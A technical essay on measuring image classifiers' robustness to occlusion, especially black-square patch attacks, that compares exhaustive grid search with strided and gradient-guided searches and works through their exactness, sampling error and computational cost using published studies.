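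### Grey blobs, leaves, rain and coloured strokes

A black square has no texture, and texture can make an occluder much more harmful. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) trained a vision transformer to distinguish 196 kinds of car, then covered up to 90% of the test images with irregular blobs of plain grey or cut-outs of vegetation, smoke or rubble. When the network had seen no occlusion in training, textured blobs reduced its accuracy more than grey ones did, and vegetation and rubble reduced it more than smoke. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network suggest a reason, because these regions stayed on the visible parts of the car with grey blobs but often moved onto the occluder with vegetation and rubble.

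Gijzen and colleagues used this finding to build a defence. Their system detects the occluder, paints it grey, estimates how much of the image it covers, and passes the result to a network trained for that amount of occlusion. The system scored 23.7 points higher than a network trained only on clean images, on a scale that summarises accuracy over all levels of occlusion. Part of the gain comes from choosing among several networks, so the figure overstates the benefit of removing the occluder's texture.

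Resistance to plain masks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to occlusion by real objects. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) reached this conclusion after comparing people and networks on heavily occluded objects. Kassaw and colleagues criticise that study for its small test set of 500 images, all of vehicles and mostly with artificial occluders, but their own results support the same conclusion. Occluders with holes, such as fences and leaves, reduced networks' accuracy far more than people's, and convolutional networks were affected most.

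The arrangement of the hidden pixels matters even when their colour and number stay the same. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on 18 types of military vehicle. The researchers covered 0% to 100% of each image in grey, in steps of 5%. Some patterns were contiguous, such as a cover sliding in from the left or six vertical bars, and others were dispersed, such as thin streaks of rain or snowflakes one to three pixels wide. The researchers averaged the accuracy over all levels of cover and divided it by the accuracy on uncovered images, so a model whose accuracy never fell would score 100%.

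One transformer model averaged 78.9% for contiguous patterns and 61.3% for dispersed ones. The first average includes a pattern of randomly covered grid cells, which the paper's text classes as dispersed but its tables class as contiguous. Moving this pattern to the dispersed group changes the averages to 80.0% and 66.4% and narrows the gap from 17.6 to 13.5 points. With 80% of the image covered, the bars reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points and the rain by 60.2.

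Dispersed patterns have far more edge for the same area, which fits the idea that edges mislead networks. But they also leave no part of the vehicle intact, so lost evidence could explain some of the gap. Comparing two models that were equally accurate on uncovered images gives better evidence. With the sliding cover, a convolutional model scored 72.2% and a transformer 74.8%, but with snow they scored 38.2% and 60.0%. Both models had the same pixels, so the large difference under snow must come from how they processed the image. The test set had only around 30 images per vehicle type, and van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation once, but a gap of more than 20 points is unlikely to be chance.

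A single black square is contiguous and plain, so by these measures it is one of the milder occluders. The attack can still be severe, because the attacker picks the worst location for each image, whereas these studies averaged results over random, fixed or naturally occurring occluders. If only one of an image's 961 possible squares fools a classifier, a random square will fool it about 0.1% of the time, but the image still counts fully toward robust error.

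*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses a random search to find harmful placements for thin strokes that cover about 2% of an ImageNet photograph. It also compares white strokes with strokes whose colour the search can choose. Letting the search choose the colour raised the attack's success rate from 95.2% to 98.4% on a ResNet-50 and from 91.4% to 95.2% on a vision transformer, and reduced the average number of search steps by about a quarter or more. An attacker with more options should do at least as well under any thorough search, so these gains do not show that white is a weak colour. The comparison also leaves out black, so it does not show how much of a black square's effect is due to its colour.

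## Full grid search and why its answer is exact

For a 2-by-2 black square on a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation set has 962 entries: the original image and one masked version for each of the square's 961 possible locations. A full grid search runs the classifier on every entry. Clarysse and colleagues evaluated their networks this way.

### The algorithm

The program first classifies the unaltered image. It then blackens the square at each location in turn and classifies the result. If any of the 962 predictions differs from the true class, the image counts towards the robust error.

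The same answers also give the standard error and the susceptibility, which is the share of test images whose predicted class changes under at least one square. One run can therefore produce all three numbers:

```
wrong = 0;  lost = 0;  changed = 0

for each test image x with true class y:
    clean  = predict(x)
    masked = [ predict(x with the square at (i, j) set to black)
               for i = 1, ..., 31 and j = 1, ..., 31 ]

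    if clean ≠ y:                                add 1 to wrong
    if clean ≠ y, or any entry of masked ≠ y:    add 1 to lost
    if any entry of masked ≠ clean:              add 1 to changed

standard error = wrong   / number of test images
robust error   = lost    / number of test images
susceptibility = changed / number of test images
```

If the classifier's prediction on the clean image is correct, the program can stop searching at the first wrong prediction, which determines both the robust error and the susceptibility for that image. If the clean prediction is wrong, the image already counts toward robust error, but the program still has to search for a changed prediction to measure susceptibility.

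### Why the result is exact

Call the original image $x_0$ and its masked versions $x_1,\dots,x_{961}$. Let $\ell_k$ be 1 if the classifier gets $x_k$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The formula for robust error asks for

$$\max(\ell_0,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_{961})$$

The program computes every number on this list, so it finds the true maximum. Averaging these maxima over the test images gives the exact share of images that the attack defeats.

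The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's structure. The loss can have any number of peaks, and the classifier need not be differentiable or even be a neural network. The proof requires only that the classifier always returns the same output for the same image.

Full grid search also supplies evidence for each verdict. For a lost image, the evidence is the location of a square that causes a misclassification, which anyone can check. For an image that survives, the complete list of correct outputs is a certificate that no square in the search causes one. Most certificates for neural networks require calculations on the network's internals, but this one requires only its outputs.

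*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes VeriVis, a general tool built on this principle. VeriVis generates every distinct version of an image that a given kind of change can produce, and runs the system under test on all of them. Pei, Cao and colleagues applied it to fifteen computer vision systems, including commercial services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon whose internals they could not see. One of their twelve kinds of change is a fixed mask that can go anywhere in the image, and their formula for the number of positions also gives 961 for a 2-by-2 square on a CIFAR-10 image.

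On average, the systems passed every check on about 31.7% of the test images. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as existing gradient-based methods. Pei and colleagues point out that the number of checks depends on the kind of change and the size of the image, not on how complex the system is.

### Why the highest loss can miss an error

Attack programs often keep the altered image with the highest cross-entropy loss and check whether the classifier gets that one wrong. This shortcut can miss an error even if the program has computed the loss at every location. Suppose there are three classes and only two locations matter:

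| Location | True class | Second class | Third class | Answer | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | right | 1.02 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | wrong | 0.80 |

The loss is higher at A, so a program that keeps only A would record the image as robust, even though the square at B fools the classifier. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the true class, but the predicted class also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. At A it is split evenly between two classes, which both stay below the true class, while at B it all goes to one class, which becomes the prediction.

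Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) give a general version of this example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. With $K$ classes, a classifier can be right while giving the true class a probability just above $1/K$, if the other classes are all close to $1/K$. The loss is then almost $\ln K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. The classifier can also be wrong while giving the true class a probability just below one half, if a single other class has just over half, and the loss is then only slightly above $\ln 2$, or 0.69. As the number of classes grows, a right answer can therefore have an arbitrarily higher loss than a wrong one.

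Outside these limits, the loss alone determines whether the prediction is right. If the true class has more than half of the probability, no other class can have a higher probability. If it has less than $1/K$, the other classes average more than $1/K$, so at least one of them has a higher probability. On CIFAR-10, the prediction is therefore always right when the loss is below 0.69 and always wrong when it is above 2.30. Between these values, the evaluator has to check the prediction itself.

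With two classes, both limits equal 0.69, so if any square fools the classifier, the one with the highest loss does too. The shortcut is therefore safe for Clarysse and colleagues' infrared images of two hand gestures, but not for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

The shortcut can only make the robust error too low. To avoid this, the program can check the prediction at every location, as in the pseudocode above. If it keeps only one number per image, it should keep the largest margin over all locations, where the margin is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. The margin is −0.04 at A and +0.10 at B, so the program keeps the margin at B and finds the error. Robey and colleagues prove that some allowed alteration fools the classifier if the largest margin is positive, and that none does otherwise. They state this for small changes to every pixel,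 but the reasoning works for any perturbation set, including a list of black squares.

### Standard error plus susceptibility

Let $W$ be the event that the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong, and $C$ the event that at least one square changes its answer. If the unaltered image is wrong, it is lost whatever the squares do. If it is right, a masked version is wrong exactly when its answer differs from the first one. An image is therefore lost if $W$ or $C$ occurs, or both:

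$$\mathrm{Err}=P(W\cup C)=P(W)+P(C)-P(W\cap C)\ \le\ \text{standard error}+\text{susceptibility}$$

Clarysse and colleagues use this inequality to explain how training affects robust error. The term that it drops, $P(W\cap C)$, is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong at first and then changes its mind about. This share can be large. For a ResNet34 that they trained in the ordinary way on 500 CIFAR-10 images, they report a standard error of 44%, a robust error of 64% and a susceptibility of 50%. The overlap is 44 + 50 − 64 = 30 points, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

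| Share of test images | No square changes the answer | Some square changes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the unaltered image | 36% | 20% | 56% |
| Wrong on the unaltered image | 14% | 30% | 44% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Of the 50% susceptibility, 20 points come from test images where the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one. The other 30 points come from images the network already misclassified. Some squares may correct the answer on these images, which also counts towards susceptibility. Using the 50% as the share of images with newly wrong answers would overstate the damage by a factor of 2.5.

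The table also shows that the network's wrong answers were less stable than its right ones. For 68% of the wrong answers (30 of 44), at least one square changed the answer, compared with 36% of the right ones (20 of 56). The same calculation for the other three ordinarily trained networks in the preprint gives 67% to 71% for wrong answers and 25% to 32% for right ones. This is probably because the network scores two or more classes almost equally in many of the wrong answers, so a small change in the image can alter the result.

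In the conference version, Clarysse and colleagues add a lower bound on robust error of the standard error plus half the susceptibility for their artificial two-class dataset. Equivalently, at least half of the inputs whose answers change were classified correctly before the attack. This makes sense for that dataset because the inputs whose answers change lie near the classifier's dividing line, and at any given distance from the line, more inputs lie on the right side than on the wrong one. The bound does not hold on CIFAR-10, where it would require the ResNet34 to have a robust error of at least 44 + 25 = 69%, but the measured value is 64%.

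For any classifier, neither the susceptibility nor the standard error can exceed the robust error. From the 44% and the 50% alone, we could conclude only that the ResNet34's robust error is between 50% and 94%. This range is too wide to be useful, so evaluators should report the robust error itself.

Susceptibility ignores the true class, as does Pei and colleagues' definition of safety. They call a classifier "locally $k$-safe" on an image if its top answer for every altered version is among its top $k$ answers for the original. With $k=1$, the answer must never change, so susceptibility is the share of images on which the classifier is not 1-safe. A classifier that labeled every image a frog would have a susceptibility of zero but a standard error of 90% on CIFAR-10.

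### Sampling error and randomness

Clarysse and colleagues describe their evaluation as exact in one place and as a "good approximation" of robust accuracy in another. Both descriptions are correct. The search is exact for each test image, but the robust accuracy estimated from those images still has sampling error.

If a share $p$ of $n$ independent test images is lost, the 95% margin of error is about

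$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust error of 64% on 10,000 images, the margin is 0.9 percentage points either way. The hand-gesture test set has only 200 images, so the margin at the same error would be 6.7 points. The true margin is wider, because the 200 images come from ten people and each person's images look alike.

Kimhi and colleagues estimate sampling error by bootstrapping. A program draws images from the test set with replacement to form 1,000 new test sets, and recomputes the result on each. For black squares this takes almost no extra computation, because the program only needs to store whether each image was lost and can reuse that record without rerunning the classifier.

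Robust error also varies between training runs. Neural networks start from random parameters, so two networks trained on the same images usually have different robust errors. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Clarysse and colleagues trained three networks for each setting and reported the average and the spread. They always used the same 500 randomly selected training images, so the spread does not measure how much the result would change with a different selection.

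Some classifiers also make random choices when they classify an image. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested a defence in which the classifier takes a vote over randomly shifted and rotated copies of the image. Such a classifier can give different answers for the same image, which violates the proof's only requirement. Suppose a random classifier gets an image wrong 1% of the time, wherever the square is. Over 962 runs, the chance of at least one error is 99.99%, so the search would almost certainly count the image as lost even though no square does any harm. The evaluator could fix the random choices in advance, which makes the result exact for those choices, or run each masked image many times to estimate how often the classifier fails.

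### Locations that a search leaves out

The result is also not exact if the program skips locations. Some programs test only every second or third pixel to save time. The distance between neighbouring test locations is called the stride, and only a stride of 1 tests every location.

With a stride of 2, a program that starts at (1, 1) tests only the locations with odd row and column numbers, which are 16 × 16 = 256 of the 961 locations on a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose a network recognises a cat by an eye that fills the four pixels in rows 10 and 11 and columns 10 and 11. A square at (10, 10) would hide the whole eye, but the program skips that location. The four nearest squares it tests, at (9, 9), (9, 11), (11, 9) and (11, 11), each hide only one pixel of the eye, so the program could easily record the image as robust.

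The benchmark of patch positions by Kimhi and colleagues uses a stride of 2, so it covers only about a quarter of the possible positions, although they call it "spatially exhaustive". The full design, with ten patches in three sizes on 50,000 images, would give about 19 billion placements, but the first release contains only about 100 million predictions. The success rates they report for the best position could therefore be too low.

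The 2022 preprint by Clarysse and colleagues has a smaller discrepancy in its CIFAR-10 experiments, where it gives 900 forward passes per image instead of 961. Two formulas in its section on hand gestures suggest that they counted 30 positions per side instead of 31. In the first, the row and column of a square of side $m$ on a 200-by-200 image run from 1 to $200-m$, although $201-m$ positions fit along each side. The second, for cropping 200-by-200 windows out of 640-by-240 images, uses 440 by 40 positions, although 441 by 41 fit.

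This may be only an arithmetic slip, and it does not show that the program skipped any locations. The conference version does not give the figure. If a program did use a 30-by-30 grid, it would miss 61 squares, or 6.3% of the total. Only those squares reach the last row and column of the image, so the 63 pixels along the bottom and right edges would never turn black.

The effect on robust error would probably be small. The program would wrongly record an image as robust only if every square that fools the classifier were among the missing 61. If one square fooled the classifier, and it were equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of this error would be 6.3%. For two such squares placed independently, the chance would be about 0.4%. It could be higher for two because squares that fool the classifier probably cluster, since neighbouring squares overlap. But the edges of a photograph often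 show only background, which could make the error less likely.

Even a full search says nothing certain about squares of other sizes or colours, which have different perturbation sets.

### Rotations and translations

Grid search is exact for black squares because their locations are whole numbers of pixels. A grid can only test a sample of changes that vary continuously. For example, Clarysse and colleagues tested 65 brightness levels from a continuous range in another of their attacks, and they describe this search as approximate.

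Rotations and translations, meaning shifts of the whole image, are the best-studied case. Engstrom and colleagues allowed the attacker to rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. They compared three ways of finding a harmful combination:

- a gradient search, which started from a random combination and took 200 steps in the direction that raised the loss
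- ten random combinations, of which they kept the worst
- a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of 775 combinations

The table gives the errors that they found for ordinary networks, converted from the accuracies in their paper.

| Dataset | Unaltered images | Gradient search | Worst of ten random | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 74.0% |
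| CIFAR-10 | 7.4% | 37.3% | 79.9% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 36.9% | 52.2% | 68.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient search missed most of the errors that the grid found, and ten random guesses did far better than 200 gradient steps. To see why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for several images as the angle and shift varied. The plots had many low peaks where a gradient search could get stuck. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient barely indicates which way to move. For attacks that change every pixel slightly, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that searches from different starting points reached similar losses.

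Rotating or shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, so lost content might have caused some of the errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the bordered images. On CIFAR-10, grid search still produced an error of 93.5%, so cropping was not the main cause.

The grid result is a lower bound, although Engstrom and colleagues treat it as the ground truth. The 31 angles are 2 degrees apart. The five shifts on CIFAR-10 are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, so the grid omits a shift of exactly one pixel. These gaps matter because the angles that fool a network do not form one continuous range, so a harmful angle can lie between two harmless ones.

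In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) measured how much such a grid can miss. They tested networks trained to resist rotations and shifts, first on a grid of 775 combinations and then on one of 7,500 (10 shifts in each direction and 75 angles). The errors below are for three training methods on CIFAR-10, again converted from accuracies.

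| Training method | Grid of 775 | Grid of 7,500 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, with altered and unaltered images | 31.9% | 34.3% | 2.4 points |
| Adversarial training, with altered images only | 29.7% | 31.7% | 2.1 points |
| Adversarial training, with a penalty for changed outputs | 24.1% | 25.4% | 1.3 points |

Yang and colleagues considered these increases small and used the coarser grid for their other experiments. The coarser grid is reasonable for comparing training methods that differ by many points, and the order of the three methods stayed the same. But the increases show that it was not exact, and a still finer grid might find more errors. If the 10 shifts are evenly spaced from −3 to 3 pixels, the finer grid leaves out a shift of zero, which the coarser one includes. Counting every image on which either grid finds an error would then give a better lower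 bound than the finer grid alone.

They also confirmed that gradient searches are weak against this kind of attack. They trained one CIFAR-10 network on rotations and shifts found by gradient search. The same kind of search then found an error of 11.2% on that network, while the 775-point grid found 35.7%.

Pei and colleagues showed that rotations can be reduced to a finite list if the program moves every pixel to the nearest whole-number position. Many slightly different angles then produce the same picture, so testing one angle for each distinct picture covers them all. For rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction on a 299-by-299 image, the list can contain 95,496 angles. The method does not apply directly to the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues or by Yang and colleagues, because their programs blend neighbouring pixels instead of rounding positions, so a tiny change of angle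 can slightly change the picture.

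## What a full grid search costs

An $m$-by-$m$ square has $(N-m+1)^2$ possible locations on an $N$-by-$N$ image, so a full grid search needs that many forward passes (runs of the classifier) per image. The table excludes the extra pass for the unaltered image. Its last two rows use the sizes of Clarysse and colleagues' hand-gesture test set and Wu and colleagues' face test set.

| Test set | Image side | Square side | Passes per image | Images | Total passes |
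|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2 | 961 | 10,000 | 9.61 million |
| ImageNet | 224 | 32 | 37,249 | 50,000 | 1.86 billion |
| Hand gestures | 200 | 25 | 30,976 | 200 | 6.2 million |
| Faces | 224 | 70 | 24,025 | 470 | 11.3 million |

The size of the image affects the amount of computation more than the size of the square does. If the image's height and width both double, the number of locations for the square roughly quadruples. A convolutional network also needs about four times as much computation to process an image with four times as many pixels, so the whole search takes about 16 times as much.

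### Running time

NVIDIA measured a ResNet-50 training at 2,375 images per second on one A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and at 17,400 on eight. At these speeds, the ImageNet search would take about nine days on one chip or 30 hours on eight.

A ResNet-18 needs less than half as many operations per image as a ResNet-50 (1.82 billion against 4.12 billion), according to MMClassification's list of image classifiers, *Model Zoo Summary*. If running time is proportional to the number of operations, one A100 could process about 5,400 images per second with a ResNet-18. The ImageNet search would then take four days, and the CIFAR-10 search half an hour.

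These times are probably too long. NVIDIA measured training speed, and training also requires a backward pass on each image to compute gradients, which usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Newer chips are also faster. The CIFAR-10 time is especially likely to be too long, because a CIFAR-10 image has 1/49 as many pixels as a 224-by-224 photograph.

### Why the same search costs far more in training

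Adversarial training needs a new search for every training image in every epoch (one pass through the training set). Old results are of little use because each update to the network's parameters may change which location is worst. Clarysse and colleagues also crop and flip the training images at random, so the network rarely sees exactly the same image twice.

Running a full grid search on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in each of 100 epochs requires 50,000 × 100 × 961 = 4.8 billion forward passes, the same number as 500 full searches of the test set. At the ResNet-18 speed above, this takes about ten days. Ordinary training uses the equivalent of roughly three forward passes per image per epoch, counting the backward pass as two. The search adds 961, so training takes about 320 times as much compute.

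Clarysse and colleagues therefore searched every location only at test time. During training, they used the gradient to choose a few locations to test. They wrote in their preprint that a full search during training would take too much computation, and in the conference version they called it "computationally intractable".

That claim is too strong for their smallest experiments. With 500 training images and 100 epochs, a full search needs 500 × 100 × 961 ≈ 48 million forward passes, as many as five grid-search evaluations of the test set. They had to evaluate each trained network on the test set at least once anyway. The full search would have added about two and a half hours per network at the same cautiously estimated speed.

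The total for the whole study is larger because it includes three networks for each setting, tuning of the learning rate and another training parameter, and a repeat of the comparison with larger training sets. Thirty runs on 500 images would need 1.44 billion passes, or about three days on one A100. That is a lot of computation for one experiment, but it is feasible. "Intractable" better describes the runs with tens of thousands of images, though even those would be possible with a large enough budget.

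Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, made a similar choice for a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. During training, their method picks the patch location at random, because they consider it "computationally prohibitive" to compute even the initial loss at every location. At test time, they searched all locations and ran 20 steps of optimisation on the patch's contents at each one.

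### A shortcut for linear classifiers

Clarysse and colleagues did use a full search in training for their hand-gesture classifier, which is a logistic regression. This kind of classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_p$ by a weight $\theta_p$ and adds up the results. They describe the search as rather slow, but a linear classifier allows a much faster one. Blackening a window $W$ changes the score by a simple amount:

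$$\sum_p \theta_p x_p \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_p \theta_p x_p-\sum_{p\in W}\theta_p x_p$$

The worst window is the one whose sum of $\theta_p x_p$ contributes most to the right answer. A program can find it without running the classifier again by building a table of running totals, in which each entry is the sum of $\theta_p x_p$ over all pixels above and to the left. It can then compute the sum for any window from four entries. For a 25-by-25 square on a 200-by-200 image, the whole search takes around 200,000 arithmetic operations, whereas running the classifier at all 30,976 locations takes 1.2 billion multiplications.

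Clarysse and colleagues' formula for the worst location sums only the weights, leaving out the pixel values and the true class. Taken literally, it would select the same square for every image. The formula may be shorthand, but anyone reproducing the experiment should sum the products $\theta_p x_p$ and reverse the sign for the other class.

### Savings that keep the result exact

Neural networks have no such shortcut, but an evaluator who needs only the robust error can still skip misclassified images and stop at the first error. The saving from stopping early depends on how many squares cause one. If $k$ of the 961 locations fool the classifier and the program tests them in random order, it needs on average

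$$\frac{961+1}{k+1}$$

passes to find one. That is 481 passes for a single harmful location and 96 for nine.

For the ordinarily trained ResNet34 of Clarysse and colleagues, the program can skip the 44% of test images that the network misclassified, but it needs all 961 passes for each of the 36% that the network classified correctly under every square. The remaining 20% need between one and 961 passes each, so the search takes between 36% and 56% of the passes in a full search. An evaluator who also wants the susceptibility saves at most half of the passes, because no square changed the network's answer on 50% of the images, and confirming this requires testing every location.

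Stopping at the first misclassification saves less computation as classifiers become more robust. If a classifier has a robust error of 5%, the program has to test every location on 95% of the images. In adversarial training, the search can't stop early because it has to find the square with the highest loss, and a later square may have a higher loss than any tested so far.

Testing locations in a good order helps the program find errors sooner. It could start with locations where the gradient is large, or with a coarse grid spread over the image. The result stays exact as long as the program tests all the other locations if none of these produces an error.

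Batching means running the network on many masked images at once, which makes better use of the hardware. Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating Deep CNN Inference*, found that batching alone made their computations less than twice as fast. Batching also makes early stopping less effective, because the program can detect an error only when the whole batch is finished. With batches of 128, an image needs at most eight batches. Dividing the work among several chips shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

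Batch size and number format can affect the last digits of a network's output, which may change the prediction when two classes are almost tied. The search is therefore exact only for the batch size and number format used, and the evaluator should keep both fixed when comparing results.

### Recomputing only what the square affects

The masked versions of an image are nearly identical, so most of the calculations in a full search repeat earlier ones. Nakandala and colleagues built a tool called Krypton to avoid this repetition when making occlusion maps, which show how much the probability of a class falls when a patch covers each part of an image. These maps require the same forward passes as a grid search. They cite one image that needed 500,000 passes, which took an hour on a graphics processor (GPU).

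Krypton first runs the network on the unaltered image and stores the output of every layer. For each location of the patch, it then recomputes only the values that the patch can affect. In a convolutional layer, each output depends on a small window of inputs. If the layer's filter is $k$ cells wide and moves $s$ cells at a time, a changed region of width $w$ produces a changed region of width at most

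$$w'=\left\lceil\frac{w+k-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

in the output, up to the width of the whole layer. The brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a 2-by-2 square enters a series of layers that are 32 cells wide, with 3-by-3 filters that move one cell at a time. The changed region is 4 cells wide after the first layer, 6 after the second and 8 after the third. It covers 1.6% of the first layer's output and 14% of the fifth's. By the fifteenth layer it can cover the whole output, and from then on recomputing only the changed region saves no work.

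For most of the networks that they examined, Nakandala and colleagues calculated that this method could reduce the number of operations by a factor of two to three on images of 224 by 224 pixels. They then measured the actual speed-up with a 16-by-16 patch and a stride of 4, compared with ordinary batched computation:

| Network | Speed-up on a GPU | Speed-up on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
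| VGG16 | 3.9 times | 5.4 times |
| ResNet18 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| Inception3 | 0.7 times | 1.5 times |

Inception3 became slower on the GPU. The method saves arithmetic but copies many small pieces of stored data, which leaves the GPU waiting for memory. A simple first version was slower than full recomputation, so Nakandala and colleagues wrote code to copy the pieces in parallel.

A 1.6-fold speed-up would cut the four-day ImageNet search with a ResNet-18 to two and a half days. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since a 32-by-32 square affects more of each layer than a 16-by-16 patch. CIFAR-10 networks may also gain less, because the changed region soon reaches the edges of such a small image. Vision transformers would gain almost nothing, because the square's effect spreads to every patch nearly at once.

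### Savings that can miss errors

A larger stride is the simplest way to reduce the cost further. With a stride of $S$, the number of locations falls to

$$\left\lceil\frac{N-m+1}{S}\right\rceil^2$$

or about $1/S^2$ of the total. Wu and colleagues used a stride of 5 for faces and 2 for traffic signs when they looked for the best position for a grey rectangle. For rectangles that lie completely inside the image, this leaves 4% of the locations for faces and about a quarter for signs:

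| Images | Rectangle | All locations | Stride | Locations tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 224 × 224 | 70 × 70 | 24,025 | 5 | 961 |
| Faces, 224 × 224 | 100 × 50 | 21,875 | 5 | 875 |
| Traffic signs, 32 × 32 | 7 × 7 | 676 | 2 | 169 |
| Traffic signs, 32 × 32 | 10 × 5 | 644 | 2 | 168 |

Their printed algorithm gives more positions because it uses $N/S$ per side without subtracting the size of the rectangle. That makes 256 positions for signs and, rounding down, 1,936 for faces. Some of these rectangles would extend past the edge of the image.

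A stride does more harm when the square is small. Away from the far edges, every possible position of a 70-by-70 rectangle is within 2 pixels of a tested one in each direction, so the two overlap by at least 94% of their area. With a 7-by-7 rectangle and a stride of 2, the overlap is at least 73%. With a 2-by-2 square and the same stride, it can be as low as 25%. At a stride of 3, a search with the 2-by-2 square would blacken only 47% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

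The number of errors a coarse grid misses also depends on whether the harmful locations are clustered. Suppose they form a block of $b$ by $b$ neighbouring locations somewhere in the middle of the image. A grid with stride $S$ always hits the block if $b$ is at least $S$, and otherwise hits it with probability about $(b/S)^2$. A single harmful location has a 25% chance of being found at a stride of 2 and a 4% chance at a stride of 5. An evaluator can measure the number missed by running the full search on a few hundred images and counting the errors that a coarser grid would not have found.

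A missed location matters less when the search only generates training examples, as it did for Wu and colleagues, because a slightly weaker rectangle is still useful.

Krypton also offers a two-stage search, which first tests locations across the whole image with a large stride, then tests every location in just the regions where the probability of the predicted class fell most. On a CIFAR-10 image, a first stage with a stride of 4 would test 64 locations. Testing a quarter of all locations in the second stage would add about 240, bringing the total to roughly 300 instead of 961.

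This two-stage search, combined with an approximation that limits how far the changed region can spread through the network, made VGG16 run 16 times as fast on a GPU for retinal scans. Nakandala and colleagues judged the approximate maps by how similar they look to the exact ones. That is a sensible test for a picture that a doctor will inspect, but an approximate map can look almost identical to the exact one and still miss the only square that changes the prediction. They also warn that a large first stride may overlook regions smaller than the patch.

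### Testing fewer images

If a full search on every image would take too much compute, an evaluator can run it on a random sample. The result for each image is still exact, but the sampling error grows. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a 32-by-32 square, the search needs 37 million passes, which take about four and a half hours at the ResNet-50 speed above. The 95% margin of error is at most 3.1 percentage points.

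For the same amount of computation, a full search on a sample of the test images is usually better than a larger stride on all of them. On CIFAR-10, searching all 10,000 test images with a stride of 2 takes about as much computation as a full search on 2,700. At a robust error of 64%, the smaller sample widens the margin of error from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. The larger stride keeps the narrower margin but underestimates the robust error by an unknown amount. When comparing two classifiers, the evaluator should test both on the same images, so that an unusually hard sample affects both results.

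Wu and colleagues tested their defences against the sticker attack on only 40 stop signs, so an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. Testing a plain 7-by-7 square at every location on all 40 signs would take only 27,040 forward passes, so computing time was not the obstacle to an exact search.

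## Faster searches that test only some locations

Clarysse and colleagues avoided running a classifier 961 times on every training image by using the gradient to pick a few promising locations and testing only those. They adapted the method from Wu and colleagues, who had used it to place grey rectangles. This top-K gradient search needs a few passes per image, but it can miss squares that fool the classifier.

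### Top-K gradient search step by step

For each image, the search has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered image, compute the loss, and run a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
2. Give every possible window a score based on the gradient values inside it.
3. Keep the K windows with the highest scores.
4. Blacken each of these windows in turn, run the classifier on the result, and keep the square that gives the highest loss.

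Let $g_p$ be the gradient at pixel value $p$. A 2-by-2 window $W$ on a colour image contains 12 such values. Wu and colleagues add up their squares, and Clarysse and colleagues add up their absolute values:

$$S_{\text{sq}}(W)=\sum_{p\in W} g_p^2,\qquad S_{\text{abs}}(W)=\sum_{p\in W}|g_p|$$

The two scores can rank windows differently. For example, if one window has a single gradient of 3, another has four gradients of 1, and all their other gradients are zero, the first has the larger sum of squares (9 to 4) and the second has the larger sum of absolute values (4 to 3).

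Wu and colleagues kept 30 candidates for faces and 10 for traffic signs, chosen from a grid with a stride of 5 or 2. Clarysse and colleagues used K = 4 for their main CIFAR-10 results. K = 16 also appears in the conference version's description of the attack.

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the whole search takes the equivalent of 7 forward passes at K = 4 and 19 at K = 16. A full grid search takes 962, including one for the unaltered image. Scoring the windows adds very little compute, because a program can use the same kind of table of running totals that speeds up the search for linear classifiers.

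The K candidates may all cover nearly the same part of the image. Away from the border, each pixel belongs to four different 2-by-2 windows. If one pixel has a far larger gradient than any other, those four windows rank highest, and a search with K = 4 examines only one spot. The problem is greater for large rectangles. With a 70-by-70 rectangle and a stride of 5, a pixel near the middle of a face lies inside 196 of the windows on the grid, so all 30 candidates could cover the same feature. A program could spread out its tests by skipping any window that overlaps one already on the list.

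### What the score leaves out

If each pixel value $x_p$ changes by a small amount $\delta_p$, the loss changes by about $\sum_p g_p\delta_p$. Blackening a window changes each value inside it from $x_p$ to 0, so $\delta_p=-x_p$ there and 0 elsewhere. To first order, the change in the loss is therefore

$$\Delta L(W)\approx-\sum_{p\in W} g_p\,x_p$$

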